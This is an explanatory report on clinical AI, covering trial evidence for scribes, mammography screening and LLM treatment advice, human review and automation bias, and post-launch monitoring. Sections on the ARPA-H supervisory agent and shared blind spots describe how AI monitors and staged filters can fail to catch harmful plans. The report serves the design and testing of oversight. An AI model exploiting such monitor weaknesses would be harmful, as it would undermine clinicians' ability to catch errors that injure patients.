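Other evidence on time is weaker. A 2026 systematic review, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, rates the certainty of the time savings as low, and its combined estimate is compatible with no saving. Doctors' impressions of how much time they save are unreliable. In a non-randomised pilot, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, computer logs showed that frequent users saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes, while most participants believed they were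 saving hours every week.

These findings do not show that scribes improve treatment. The first trial measured physicians' time, workload and burnout, and their views on accuracy and safety, but did not compare their treatment decisions. Physicians reported that the notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant mistakes. If a scribe leaves out a drug allergy and nobody corrects the note, the next clinician, or an AI that relies on the record, may prescribe that drug.

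### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial measured speed, accuracy and later cancers in the same patients. It tested AI in diagnosis, not treatment, and the AI read images instead of producing text. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, the AI assigned each mammogram to one radiologist or two and helped them find suspicious areas.

ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) gives the trial's earlier results, a 44% lower reading workload and 29% more cancers detected. Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't always a benefit. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screen or within two years of the last one. If the lower workload had led to more missed cancers, interval cancers should have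 increased.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, or a ratio of 1.20, and the top of the confidence interval was just below that limit. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

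AuntMinnie's headline about this trial, *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, is wrong about interval cancers, which were slightly less common with AI. ICT&health's headline claims fewer aggressive cancers, which goes further than the evidence because Gommers and colleagues present those counts as descriptive. The trial shows that radiologists using AI can do much less reading without missing many more cancers, and that they find more cancers at screening, but it doesn't show that fewer women die of breast cancer.

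MASAI could measure all this partly because screening involves one kind of decision, made over 100,000 times in the trial, and further tests and later diagnoses eventually show whether most of the readings were right. A primary care clinic makes hundreds of different kinds of decisions, and for many of them no later test or diagnosis shows whether the clinic chose correctly.

### Speed, decisions and outcomes compared

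| Study | Speed | Quality of decisions | Patients' health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agweyu and colleagues, Kenya (GPT-4o, 2025) | No time saved: median 11 minutes in both groups | Experts rated records higher; specific treatment decisions did not clearly improve | Treatment failure 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without; adjusted odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Korom and colleagues, Kenya (GPT-4o, 2025) | Slower: 16.4 minutes with AI, 13.0 without | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors in the records | Not feeling better: 3.8% with AI, 4.3% without; not significant |
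| Abaluck and colleagues, Nigeria (LLM, 2025) | No fair comparison, because workers wrote each plan twice | Better according to doctors who read the notes; little or no better according to doctors who saw the patients | Not tested, because the advice did not affect treatment |
| Zhang and colleagues, China (stroke support system) | Not the main outcome | Better quality of stroke care | Fewer new vascular events at three months |
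| Stanford insulin trial (fixed rules, no LLM) | Best dose in a median of 15 days, over 56 with usual care | Not rated separately | Fasting glucose down 46 mg/dL, up 23 with usual care |
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, US (DAX Copilot and Nabla, 2024–25) | Note-writing time down 9.5% with Nabla; no significant change with DAX | Treatment decisions not compared; occasional significant mistakes in notes | Not compared; one mild adverse event |
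| Second scribe trial, reported by Consultant360 | About 22 minutes a day saved on notes | Notes no worse; diagnosis codes more accurate | Not the main outcome |
| Gommers and colleagues, Sweden (image-reading AI, 2021–22) | Reading workload down 44% | 80.5% of cancers caught with AI, 73.8% without; same share of healthy women cleared | Interval cancers 1.55 per 1,000 with AI, 1.76 without; non-inferior |

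## Human review of AI decisions

Clinical officers in the Kenyan trial could ignore incorrect warnings from the AI. A near-autonomous system that writes whole plans also needs someone to stop its mistakes. How well a reviewer can do this depends on what they see, when they see it and what they can still change.

### Five forms of review

| Form of review | What the reviewer sees | When | What the reviewer can do |
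|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off during the visit | The plan and the patient | Before the plan takes effect | Question the patient, then approve, change or reject the plan |
| Asynchronous review | The plan, usually with the AI's notes or transcript | After the conversation, before the plan takes effect | Edit and authorise the plan, or arrange to speak to the patient |
| Review of escalated cases | Only the cases that the AI hands over | When the AI stops | Take over the decision |
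| Random samples | A share of all cases | Often after treatment has started | Contact the patient and have the fault fixed for later ones |
| A second AI | Potentially every case | Within seconds | Block the action or call a human, if the designers allow it |

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes services that already work in some of these ways. At K Health, an online clinic, a chatbot interviews the patient and suggests possible treatments, but a clinician reads the transcript and deals with the patient before anyone prescribes. ASHABot answers questions from community health workers in India and sends the ones it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. Polaris contacts patients about low-risk matters, such as whether they are taking their medicines, while a separate safety agent monitors the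 conversation. With Mo, a chatbot from the health company Alan, a doctor must rate every reply within 15 minutes, which protects patients but requires a doctor to be available for every chat.

A reviewer who sees only escalated cases misses the patients whom the AI wrongly treated as routine. A random sample may include these patients, but often only after they have started treatment, as in the later phases of Utah's pilots. A clinic that relies on escalation therefore also needs to sample the cases that the AI did not escalate.

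### How g-AMIE hands its work to a doctor

Vedadi and colleagues, who all work for Google's parent company, also ran one of the most detailed tests of asynchronous review. In July 2025 they described g-AMIE ("guardrailed AMIE"), a version of AMIE that runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash. It interviews patients but doesn't give them a diagnosis or advice about their own case.

1. One agent takes the history. It starts with broad questions, moves on to questions that help it choose between possible diagnoses, and ends by asking the patient to correct its summary.
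2. A second agent checks each reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains individual advice, the agent rewrites it, up to three times.
3. A third agent writes a note with four standard parts: what the patient reported, what anyone measured, the likely diagnosis and the plan. It also drafts a message telling the patient the diagnosis and the next steps.
4. A doctor sees the transcript, note and message side by side and can edit the note and the message. The doctor then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

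Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, going through each one separately with g-AMIE, an early-career doctor, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (US clinicians who often work under a doctor's supervision). The human clinicians also had to withhold advice, and they wrote their own notes and plans. More experienced doctors, with a median of 12 years in practice, then reviewed all the cases without knowing who had done the interview. The researchers told these reviewers to act as if they would be responsible for the patient.

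| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice in the interview | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Asked about the listed warning signs | 64% | 52% | 40% |
| Put the correct diagnosis first | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Covered the recommended next steps in the plan | 39% | 34% | 33% |
| Reviewer sent the message, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
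| Raters approved of the overall result after review | 68% | 43% | 35% |

A Gemini model scored the diagnoses and next steps, but independent doctors also rated g-AMIE's diagnoses and plans higher than the human clinicians'. Its plans were much weaker than its diagnoses. They covered only about two-fifths of the steps the scenario writers had recommended, and their lead over the clinicians' plans was small.

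Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full consultation by text chat. The time for full consultations comes from an earlier AMIE study, so the comparison was not randomised. Typed consultations may also take longer than spoken ones. Reviewers spent slightly more time on g-AMIE's cases than on the human clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer.

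### What the doctors' edits did

The reviewers often edited g-AMIE's work, and saw a clinically significant reason to change the plan in half of its notes. But their edits improved the quality of its diagnosis in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. Their edits to the early-career doctors' notes improved the diagnosis in 12. The edits to g-AMIE's work also tended to worsen its choice of tests and improve its follow-up advice. Independent raters thought the reviewers had failed to edit the patient's message appropriately in 26 of the 60 scenarios.

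These results fit Emanuel's argument that a doctor's corrections can make good AI work worse. But part of the pattern may be statistical, because a diagnosis that is already good has more room to get worse than to improve. The rating scales also hardly measured some useful edits, such as corrections of factual errors. g-AMIE sometimes made such errors, and in one case it overlooked pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated a gallbladder infection as less likely. Vedadi and colleagues found that reviewers consistently corrected invented or misstated facts.

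The reviewers had no training for the task. Several said in interviews that they wanted more ways to contact the patient or arrange urgent care. A doctor who suspects that a finished transcript is missing something can do little except guess or ask for another consultation.

The conditions of the comparison also favoured the AI. Doctors learn to link their questions to a diagnosis and discuss it with the patient, but here they had to type their questions and withhold their opinion. Vedadi and colleagues warn against using the results to judge how good these clinicians are in practice. g-AMIE prepared cases for review better than clinicians who were new to this way of working, but the study doesn't show that patients would do better than if they simply saw a doctor, because the patients were actors and no group received ordinary care.

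### The first real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested another version of AMIE with 100 patients who had urgent appointments at a Boston primary care practice. Between April and November 2025, the patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before seeing their clinician. The researchers excluded mental health complaints and known pregnancies, and clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first half of the study and then on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash.

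In the study, a doctor watched each chat live through screen sharing and could stop it if anyone was at risk of harm, or if the patient became very distressed or asked to stop. No doctor had to stop a chat, but by the rule of three, 100 chats without a stop can't rule out a stop rate of 3%. Supervisors did speak to three patients during the chats. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

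The clinicians received the transcript and a summary before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they completed afterwards, they reported that they hadn't had a chance to read either. This shows how easily a busy clinic can skip a review that isn't enforced, although it was not a failed safety check, because the clinicians didn't have to authorise anything.

AMIE also wrote treatment plans, which the researchers kept from both patients and clinicians. Doctors who didn't know who had written each plan rated AMIE's about as appropriate and safe as the clinicians' own, but less practical and less cost-effective. The clinicians had more information, because they could examine the patient and had access to AMIE's list of diagnoses. Their more practical plans suggest that a reviewer who knows the clinic can improve an AI's plan, but the study didn't test this.

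Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a larger test, now under way, in the form of a randomised study with the US healthcare provider Included Health. Until such studies have results, the evidence that asynchronous review of an LLM's treatment plans protects real patients remains limited.

### When the AI is wrong

The case for human review depends on reviewers noticing bad plans. The most direct test is to give doctors bad advice on purpose.

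*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, held in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could look at recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group got the original recommendations. For the other group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

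Diagnostic reasoning scores were 84.9% for doctors with the original advice and 73.3% for those with the altered advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The advice was optional, but about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

The average covers all six cases, including the three with correct advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the loss on those was about 28 points. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors with wrong advice did worse than they would have alone. The cases also tested diagnosis, and errors in treatment plans could be even harder to spot because so many of them are omissions.

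An earlier experiment with image reading found a larger effect. In *Augmentation or erosion*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

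Experience therefore helps but doesn't solve the problem. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify. Adding an explanation doesn't reliably help, and sometimes it makes people trust a wrong recommendation more, so a clinic shouldn't assume that a longer justification from the AI makes review safer.

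Evidence from real care is more reassuring but less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, which suggests that doctors weren't copying the chatbot's text. They may have judged its output carefully, or mostly ignored it. The analysis also didn't test what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

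### When the AI is right and the doctor ignores it

Reviewers also pass over good advice, as clinical officers in the Kenyan trial and doctors in the NOHARM study often did.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported the companion trial, in which GPT-4 alone far outscored the physicians who had access to it. Some physicians may have seen a correct answer and rejected it. Others may never have seen one, because they had to write their own prompts, which may have been worse than the researchers' prompts.

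Telling doctors to be more sceptical would therefore lead them to accept fewer wrong recommendations but also to reject more correct ones. The health workers in the Nigerian study could hardly tell which of the LLM's recommendations were useful, so they would have gained little from following more or fewer of them.

### How much a reviewer adds to 1,000 plans

To judge a form of review, a clinic needs to know how many harmful plans its reviewers catch and how many good plans they make worse. The numbers in this example are invented.

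Suppose an AI writes 1,000 treatment plans, 50 of which would harm the patient. A reviewer corrects 60% of the harmful plans, which is 30, and misses the other 20. The reviewer also wrongly changes 1% of the 950 good plans, which makes another 9.5 harmful. The review therefore reduces the number of harmful plans from 50 to 29.5.

The next table keeps the same reviewer but makes the AI better.

| Harmful plans before review | Caught | Good plans made harmful | Harmful plans after review | Effect of review |
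|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 9.5 | 29.5 | 20.5 fewer |
| 20 | 12 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 2.2 fewer |
| 10 | 6 | 9.9 | 13.9 | 3.9 more |
| 1 | 0.6 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 9.4 more |

As the AI improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to catch but almost as many good plans to spoil. If *p* is the share of harmful plans, *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches and *w* the share of good plans that the reviewer wrongly changes, review reduces the number of harmful plans only if:

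*p × c > (1 − p) × w*

With *c* at 60% and *w* at 1%, the break-even point is about 16 harmful plans per 1,000.

When fewer plans are harmful, doctors also spend more time reviewing for each harmful plan they prevent. If each review takes three minutes, 1,000 reviews take 50 hours. That is about two and a half hours per harmful plan prevented if 50 of the 1,000 plans are harmful, and about 23 hours if 20 are.

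The result changes if the two kinds of mistake differ in severity. A reviewer who swaps one reasonable blood pressure drug for another does much less damage than an AI that renews losartan for someone whose kidneys are failing. If a reviewer's wrong change does a tenth as much harm as an AI error, review is worthwhile as long as the AI makes at least about 1.7 harmful plans per 1,000. A clinic with a very accurate AI might therefore tell its reviewers to step in only when they see a danger, not when they simply prefer another treatment.

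Reviewing fewer plans can also prevent more harm. Suppose the original AI escalates 100 of its 1,000 plans, including 40 of the 50 harmful ones. If the same reviewer reads only those 100, they catch 24 harmful plans and spoil 0.6 good ones. This prevents a net 23.4 harmful plans, compared with 20.5 when the reviewer reads all 1,000. But if the AI escalates only 20 of the harmful plans, the review prevents only about 11. Whether it is better to review every plan or only the escalated ones therefore depends on how reliably the AI escalates the harmful ones.

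A clinic can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by adding invented patients with known errors in their treatment plans to the review queue, and blocking those plans from reaching the pharmacy. The test also needs some good plans, to measure how many the reviewers make worse. The errors should be about as rare as they are in practice, because a doctor who has just approved 200 good plans in a row may well be less alert than the doctors in the Pakistani trial, where half of the recommendations in the altered group were wrong.

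### Whether doctors lose the skill to check

The catch rate could also fall over the years if doctors who only review plans get worse at making them. The best-known evidence for this deskilling comes from colonoscopy. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. Doctors then did some examinations with the AI and some without. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI.

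The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The number of advanced adenomas per examination and the share of examinations that found cancer did not change, although cancers were too rare for a useful comparison.

The study was observational, so the AI may not be the cause:

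- The patients differed between the two periods. The researchers adjusted for the differences they had measured, but there may have been others. One known difference makes the result more surprising, because the later group included more men, who have adenomas more often.
- It isn't clear whether chance alone decided which patients had an examination without AI in the second period. If doctors or patients had some say, the groups may not be comparable.
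- The researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking while they withdrew the instrument. Doctors who hurry find fewer adenomas.
- The fall was larger in centres that started with higher detection rates, as the researchers told The Hospitalist. Deskilling could explain this, but so could chance, since unusually high rates tend to drop back by themselves.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before the AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Less experienced doctors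 found more polyps while they had the AI, but their results showed no clear lasting change in either direction.

This trial followed the same doctors throughout, which is an advantage over comparing two periods at a centre. But it was small, and its results do not rule out a fall of about 5 percentage points among experienced doctors. It also used a different AI product. The two studies make deskilling a reasonable concern but do not establish that it happens. Neither tested whether doctors who stop writing treatment plans become worse at checking them.

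### ADVOCATE and the AI supervisor

Human reviewers are slow and miss errors, so the US research agency ARPA-H is funding an AI that would supervise other AIs, as part of its ADVOCATE programme for heart failure.

The first is an agent that patients can talk to at any hour. ARPA-H wants it to read patients' records, book appointments, give advice on diet, write and change prescriptions, and call in a human when necessary. Programme manager Haider Warraich compares its job to what a cardiologist could do over the phone, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*. Atman Health, Tempus AI and UpDoc are each building a version. In UpDoc's version, a rule system built by clinicians checks every action the conversational AI proposes before it takes effect.

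The second product is the supervisory agent, which Warraich expects to be harder to build. It should monitor the clinical agents once they are in use and detect unsafe recommendations and unfamiliar situations in real time. ARPA-H wants it to work for any disease. Stanford University is building it in three stages, each using more computing power than the last. The first looks for unusual cases, the second applies fixed rules, and the third is an agent that researches a case in depth and gives a reason for each conclusion so that a person can check it.

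If each stage passes on only what looks suspicious, a harmful plan that looks ordinary may never reach the third stage. Omissions are a particular risk. Unless one of the fixed rules requires a recent potassium test, a plan that raises the dose of a heart failure drug by the usual amount looks normal even if the patient hasn't had that test for a year.

ARPA-H announced the teams in September 2026, three months later than planned. The programme is due to run for four years and cost $62.7 million, with up to $33.7 million in the first year. After about a year, the agency plans to drop the less promising projects. The companies have 24 months, until around September 2028, to submit the patient-facing agent to the FDA.

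Kaiser Permanente will test the agents in shadow mode and in randomised trials, and Duke University will test them at five health systems and at rural sites. ARPA-H has hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to independently evaluate technical performance and clinical outcomes. The AMA's John Whyte supports better access to heart care but told reporters that autonomous AI without clear physician oversight raises serious safety concerns.

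### Testing for shared blind spots

Some evidence suggests that a second AI can help a human reviewer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw a note on ChatGPT's usual accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy score averaged from three LLMs of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the note, and a doctor still made every decision.

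An AI supervisor that acts without a doctor has to catch the errors that the agent it supervises actually makes, and its score on a test set may not show whether it does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent writes 50 harmful plans in 1,000, and its supervisor catches 90% of the harmful plans in a test set written by doctors. If it also catches 90% of the agent's harmful plans, 5 get through. But if both models learned the same outdated dosing advice, the supervisor may catch only 40% of the agent's harmful plans, and 30 get through.

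An evaluator could look for shared blind spots in several ways:

- Have experts check a random sample of the agent's plans without seeing the supervisor's verdicts. The sample must include plans that the supervisor approved, since those contain the errors that it missed. The supervisor should catch the agent's errors about as often as equally serious and difficult errors from human clinicians.
- Give the supervisor plans from agents that run on other companies' models. If it catches many more of their errors than of its own agent's, the two probably share a weakness.
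- Put a false fact into the agent's record, such as a blood sugar of 166 when the patient said 66. A supervisor that reads only the agent's record can't detect the mistake, whatever model it uses. It needs the original conversation or the reading from the meter.
- Switch off a service that both systems depend on. If the supervisor stops working, the agent should stop changing treatment too.

The NOHARM study found that using models from different companies helps when one model reviews another's plans. But such models aren't necessarily independent, because they can learn from the same texts and some cases are difficult for all of them. ARPA-H doesn't name the models behind the agents or the supervisor in its announcement of the teams.

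The first of these tests also takes a lot of expert time. A catch rate of 80% measured on 50 of the agent's own errors would still be uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. If the agent makes a harmful plan once in 100 cases, experts would have to read about 5,000 plans to find that many errors.

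## Monitoring after launch and deciding to widen or stop

Few hospitals can pay experts to read 5,000 treatment plans before launch, so most will start using an AI before anyone has found its rarer errors. They need a way to find those errors after launch and to decide beforehand how they will respond.

### The safety case and one hazard

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. England has two NHS standards for this kind of work, DCB0129 for the manufacturer of a health IT system and DCB0160 for the hospital or clinic that uses it. The current versions, 4.2 and 3.2 respectively, date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The hospital or clinic needs its own assessment because the same software may be safe in a hospital that gets blood results within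 an hour and dangerous in one that waits a week.

The law requires health bodies only to "have regard to" these versions. Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow future versions to bind both health bodies and IT suppliers. NHS England is reviewing the standards, and its focus groups named AI governance and monitoring after launch among the gaps. A hospital that fully complies with the 2018 versions will therefore still have to add much of what is described below.

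Suppose a hospital clinic wants an AI to renew blood pressure tablets. Its safety case has five parts:

- Claim: for adults on one of five listed tablets, renewal by the AI causes no more serious harm than renewal by the clinic's doctors.
- Hazards: everything the clinic can think of that could make the claim false.
- Controls: what prevents each hazard or limits the damage.
- Evidence: test results that show whether the controls work.
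- Owner: a named person who keeps the case up to date and can switch the AI off.

The hazards go into a log. It has to follow each hazard from detection through evaluation, mitigation and monitoring, with version control or timestamps, as NHS England's *Clinical Safety* specifies. An entry for our patient's losartan might look like this (all details invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The AI renews losartan for a patient who has developed kidney disease since her last prescription |
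| Possible causes | Another hospital made the diagnosis and its letter hasn't arrived; her last blood test predates the illness; she doesn't mention it |
| Possible harm | Potassium builds up in her blood and her heart stops |
| Risk before controls | Could be fatal; perhaps 1 in 10,000 renewals |
| Controls | A fixed rule blocks renewal unless the record has normal kidney and potassium results from the past six months. The AI asks about kidney problems, vomiting, diarrhoea and new medicines, and sends any "yes" to a pharmacist that day |
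| Evidence | The rule blocked all 400 test records with missing, old or abnormal results. In shadow testing, the AI skipped a question in 3 of 600 interviews |
| Risk after controls | Could still be fatal; perhaps 1 in 50,000, because a patient can fall ill after a normal test |
| Monitoring | A weekly search for patients with high potassium or a kidney injury within 30 days of a renewal |
| Trigger | If one renewal gets past the rule, the AI stops renewing all drugs that raise potassium |
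| Owner and version | Dr Helen Marsh, clinical safety officer; version 1.3, 5 October 2026 |

The two likelihoods are the weakest part of this entry. 400 successful blocks can't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 133 (by the rule of three), so "1 in 50,000" is a guess. Dr Marsh should label it as a guess and revise it as the weekly searches produce results.

### What to watch

| Signal | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
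|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | Clinicians review a sample of renewals and every reported injury | Reviewers see only what is in the record |
| Missed escalations | Clinicians review a sample of cases that the AI closed as routine | Looking only at escalated cases finds none |
| Needless escalations | Clinicians mark the escalated cases that didn't need them | A fall may mean that the AI now escalates too little |
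| Overrides | Software counts how often clinicians change the AI's decision, and why | A fall may mean better decisions or less careful clinicians |
| Subgroup results | The same measures by age, language, ethnicity and kidney function | Small groups produce few cases |
| Patients and inputs | Weekly figures for age, missing tests and typical lab values | Many changes are harmless |
| The supplier's model | Version number, plus a fixed set of test cases | The supplier may change the model without saying so |

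Overrides are the hardest of these to interpret. In February 2026 the MHRA, the UK's medical devices regulator, held a workshop on managing changes to AI devices, including an LLM that summarises patient records for NHS clinicians. Delegates doubted that clinicians would keep checking the summaries as carefully once they trusted the tool, and suggested watching for shorter review times and less feedback, according to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*. If a pharmacist's overrides fall from 6% to 2% while her typical review shrinks from 90 seconds to 20, the AI may not have improved. Planting known errors in her queue would help show whether she is still checking carefully.

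An AI's performance can also drift, meaning that it changes over time without anyone deliberately altering the product. Suppose the hospital's laboratory switches from micromoles per litre to milligrams per decilitre when reporting creatinine, a blood test of kidney function. A result of 300 for a patient with failing kidneys would now be reported as 3.4. Software that is still set up for the old units, and checks only whether the number is too high, will classify her as healthy. A weekly chart of average creatinine would reveal the problem at once, while a reviewer who reads one renewal at a time might miss it.

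The supplier of the underlying language model can cause a similar surprise by updating it. The hospital or the product's developer can ask for a contract that fixes the version and requires notice of changes. Innolitics proposed to the FDA in 2024 that developers repeat the same performance test every night. If the AI gets 95% of 200 test cases right on average, its nightly score could vary by up to about 3 points either way by chance. The test would therefore catch a large change overnight but could miss a small one for weeks.

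The hospital and the manufacturer need an agreement before launch to share their data, because each has information the other lacks. The manufacturer can combine data from many hospitals, which helps detect rare errors, but it may never learn that a patient went to an emergency department. The hospital may know about the emergency visit but has too few cases to see a pattern.

### What a 10% sample finds

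Suppose the AI makes 10,000 renewals a month and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. Clinicians review a random 10% afterwards and recognise every harmful renewal they see. On average, the number of renewals before they find the first one is:

*1 ÷ (0.10 × 0.001) = 10,000*

After 10,000 renewals, about 10 harmful ones will have occurred, and the reviewers will have seen, on average, one of them. There is a 37% chance that they will have seen none. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, they need to wait for about 30,000 renewals, of which about 30 will have been harmful.

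Making the AI safer doesn't change the expected number of harmful renewals that occur by the time reviewers find one, because that number depends only on the share of renewals clinicians review and the share of errors they recognise. If only 1 in 10,000 renewals is harmful, reviewers find the first after about 100,000 renewals, by which time there have still been about 10 harmful ones.

| Share reviewed | Harmful renewals recognised | Renewals before the first find | Harmful renewals by then |
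|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | All | 2,000 | 2 |
| 10% | All | 10,000 | 10 |
| 10% | 60% | 16,700 | 17 |
| 5% | All | 20,000 | 20 |
| 5% | 60% | 33,300 | 33 |

Sampling is also a slow way to detect that an AI has become worse. Suppose an update triples the rate of harmful renewals, so that reviewers should expect to find three in the monthly sample of 1,000 instead of one. If the hospital sets its alarm at three or more, it has only a 58% chance of noticing the change in the first month. It will also get a false alarm in about 8% of normal months, or roughly once a year.

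Clinicians can find far more harmful renewals with the same amount of work if they target their checks. Suppose 200 of the month's 10,000 renewals have a warning sign, such as a new diagnosis or a recent hospital stay, and these 200 include 6 of the 10 harmful ones. If clinicians review all 200 and a random 800 of the rest, they should find about 6.3 harmful renewals on average, compared with 1 if they review 1,000 at random.

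The hospital still needs the random 800, because targeted checks find only the kinds of error somebody thought to look for and can't show how common errors are overall. Small groups of patients may also need their own sample. If 2% of the clinic's patients need an interpreter, a random 1,000 will include only about 20 of them. The MHRA workshop discussed a skin cancer tool with the same difficulty, because UK datasets contain few images of darker skin.

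Neither kind of review will find an error caused by something missing from the record, such as ibuprofen that our patient never mentioned, but the weekly search for high potassium might still find her. Incident reports can also miss harm. ABHI, a trade body for UK health technology companies, says that software often harms patients indirectly, through misleading outputs, excessive trust or drift, so there may be no obvious failure to report. Blood pressure patients also develop kidney injuries when doctors renew their tablets, so the hospital needs to know the rate under doctors to interpret its outcome data.

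### Change plans and re-testing

An AI needs updates to keep up with new guidelines, but unrestricted updates could turn it into a system that the hospital has not tested. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer lists in advance which changes it may make, within what limits, and how it will test each one. It can then make those changes without a new regulatory review. US law already provides for these plans. UK law does not yet, although the MHRA supports them.

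Delegates at the workshop tried to work out which changes such a plan could cover. This section applies their views, which are not MHRA policy, to the AI that renews prescriptions for blood pressure tablets.

| Change | Could a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Rewording the question about dizziness | Probably, if the AI still meets its limits when re-tested |
| Adding a new guideline to the documents the AI consults | Possibly, after a structured evaluation |
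| Moving to a new version of the language model | In most cases no |
| Replacing advance approval with a 10% sample | Unclear, but less human oversight is more likely to count as a significant change |
| Including children | No, this needs a new assessment |

They also wanted to exclude any change whose effects the manufacturer can't monitor. People will probably still argue about particular changes, because a small technical edit can have a large clinical effect. For example, a pharmacist may stop reading a warning if it moves from the top of her screen to the bottom, even though the model hasn't changed.

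Small changes can also add up. Suppose the plan allows any update that lowers the AI's test score by no more than 1 percentage point from the previous version. Ten updates could lower the score from 95% to 85% without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the one at launch prevents this.

After an update, testers should run the old and new versions on the same cases several times each, and compare individual cases as well as averages. Suppose both versions miss 20 of 1,000 needed escalations. If 12 of the new version's misses are heart attacks that the old version caught, the hospital shouldn't install it, even though the averages match. A new version that passes can run in shadow mode for a while, then treat a small share of patients.

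The hospital must also be able to replace or withdraw the AI. The delegates discussed returning to the previous version, switching to another AI, or using no AI at all, and warned that working without AI may be unrealistic once staffing and routines have changed. If this clinic stopped using AI, its 10,000 monthly renewals, at five minutes each, would take pharmacists about 830 hours a month, which would require at least five full-time staff. The clinic should know before launch where those people would come from.

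Under the options in the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, a manufacturer that changes its device might only have to document the change in its own quality system, or might need the agency's authorisation first. The agency is also asking how manufacturers should detect changes to a model that another company controls (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

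### Rules for pausing, narrowing and widening

A hospital should fix its rules before launch, while it has nothing to lose by being strict. A year later the AI may be saving it five salaries, and managers will find it easier to explain away a bad month. The rules for the blood pressure clinic might be:

| Decision | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | A death or serious injury to which a renewal may have contributed; an unannounced change of model; more than a day without laboratory data | Clinicians take over all renewals |
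| Narrow by drug | One renewal gets past the kidney rule | Clinicians take over all drugs that raise potassium |
| Narrow by patient | A group of patients has twice the overall rate of missed escalations, in a sample large enough to tell | Clinicians take over that group |
| Restore advance approval | Three harmful renewals in a month's random sample of 1,000 | A pharmacist approves every renewal before it takes effect |
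| Widen | No harmful renewals in the first 3,000 random reviews, reviewers catch at least 80% of planted errors, and kidney injuries are no more common than under doctors by a margin set in advance | The clinic adds one drug or reduces review, but not both at once |

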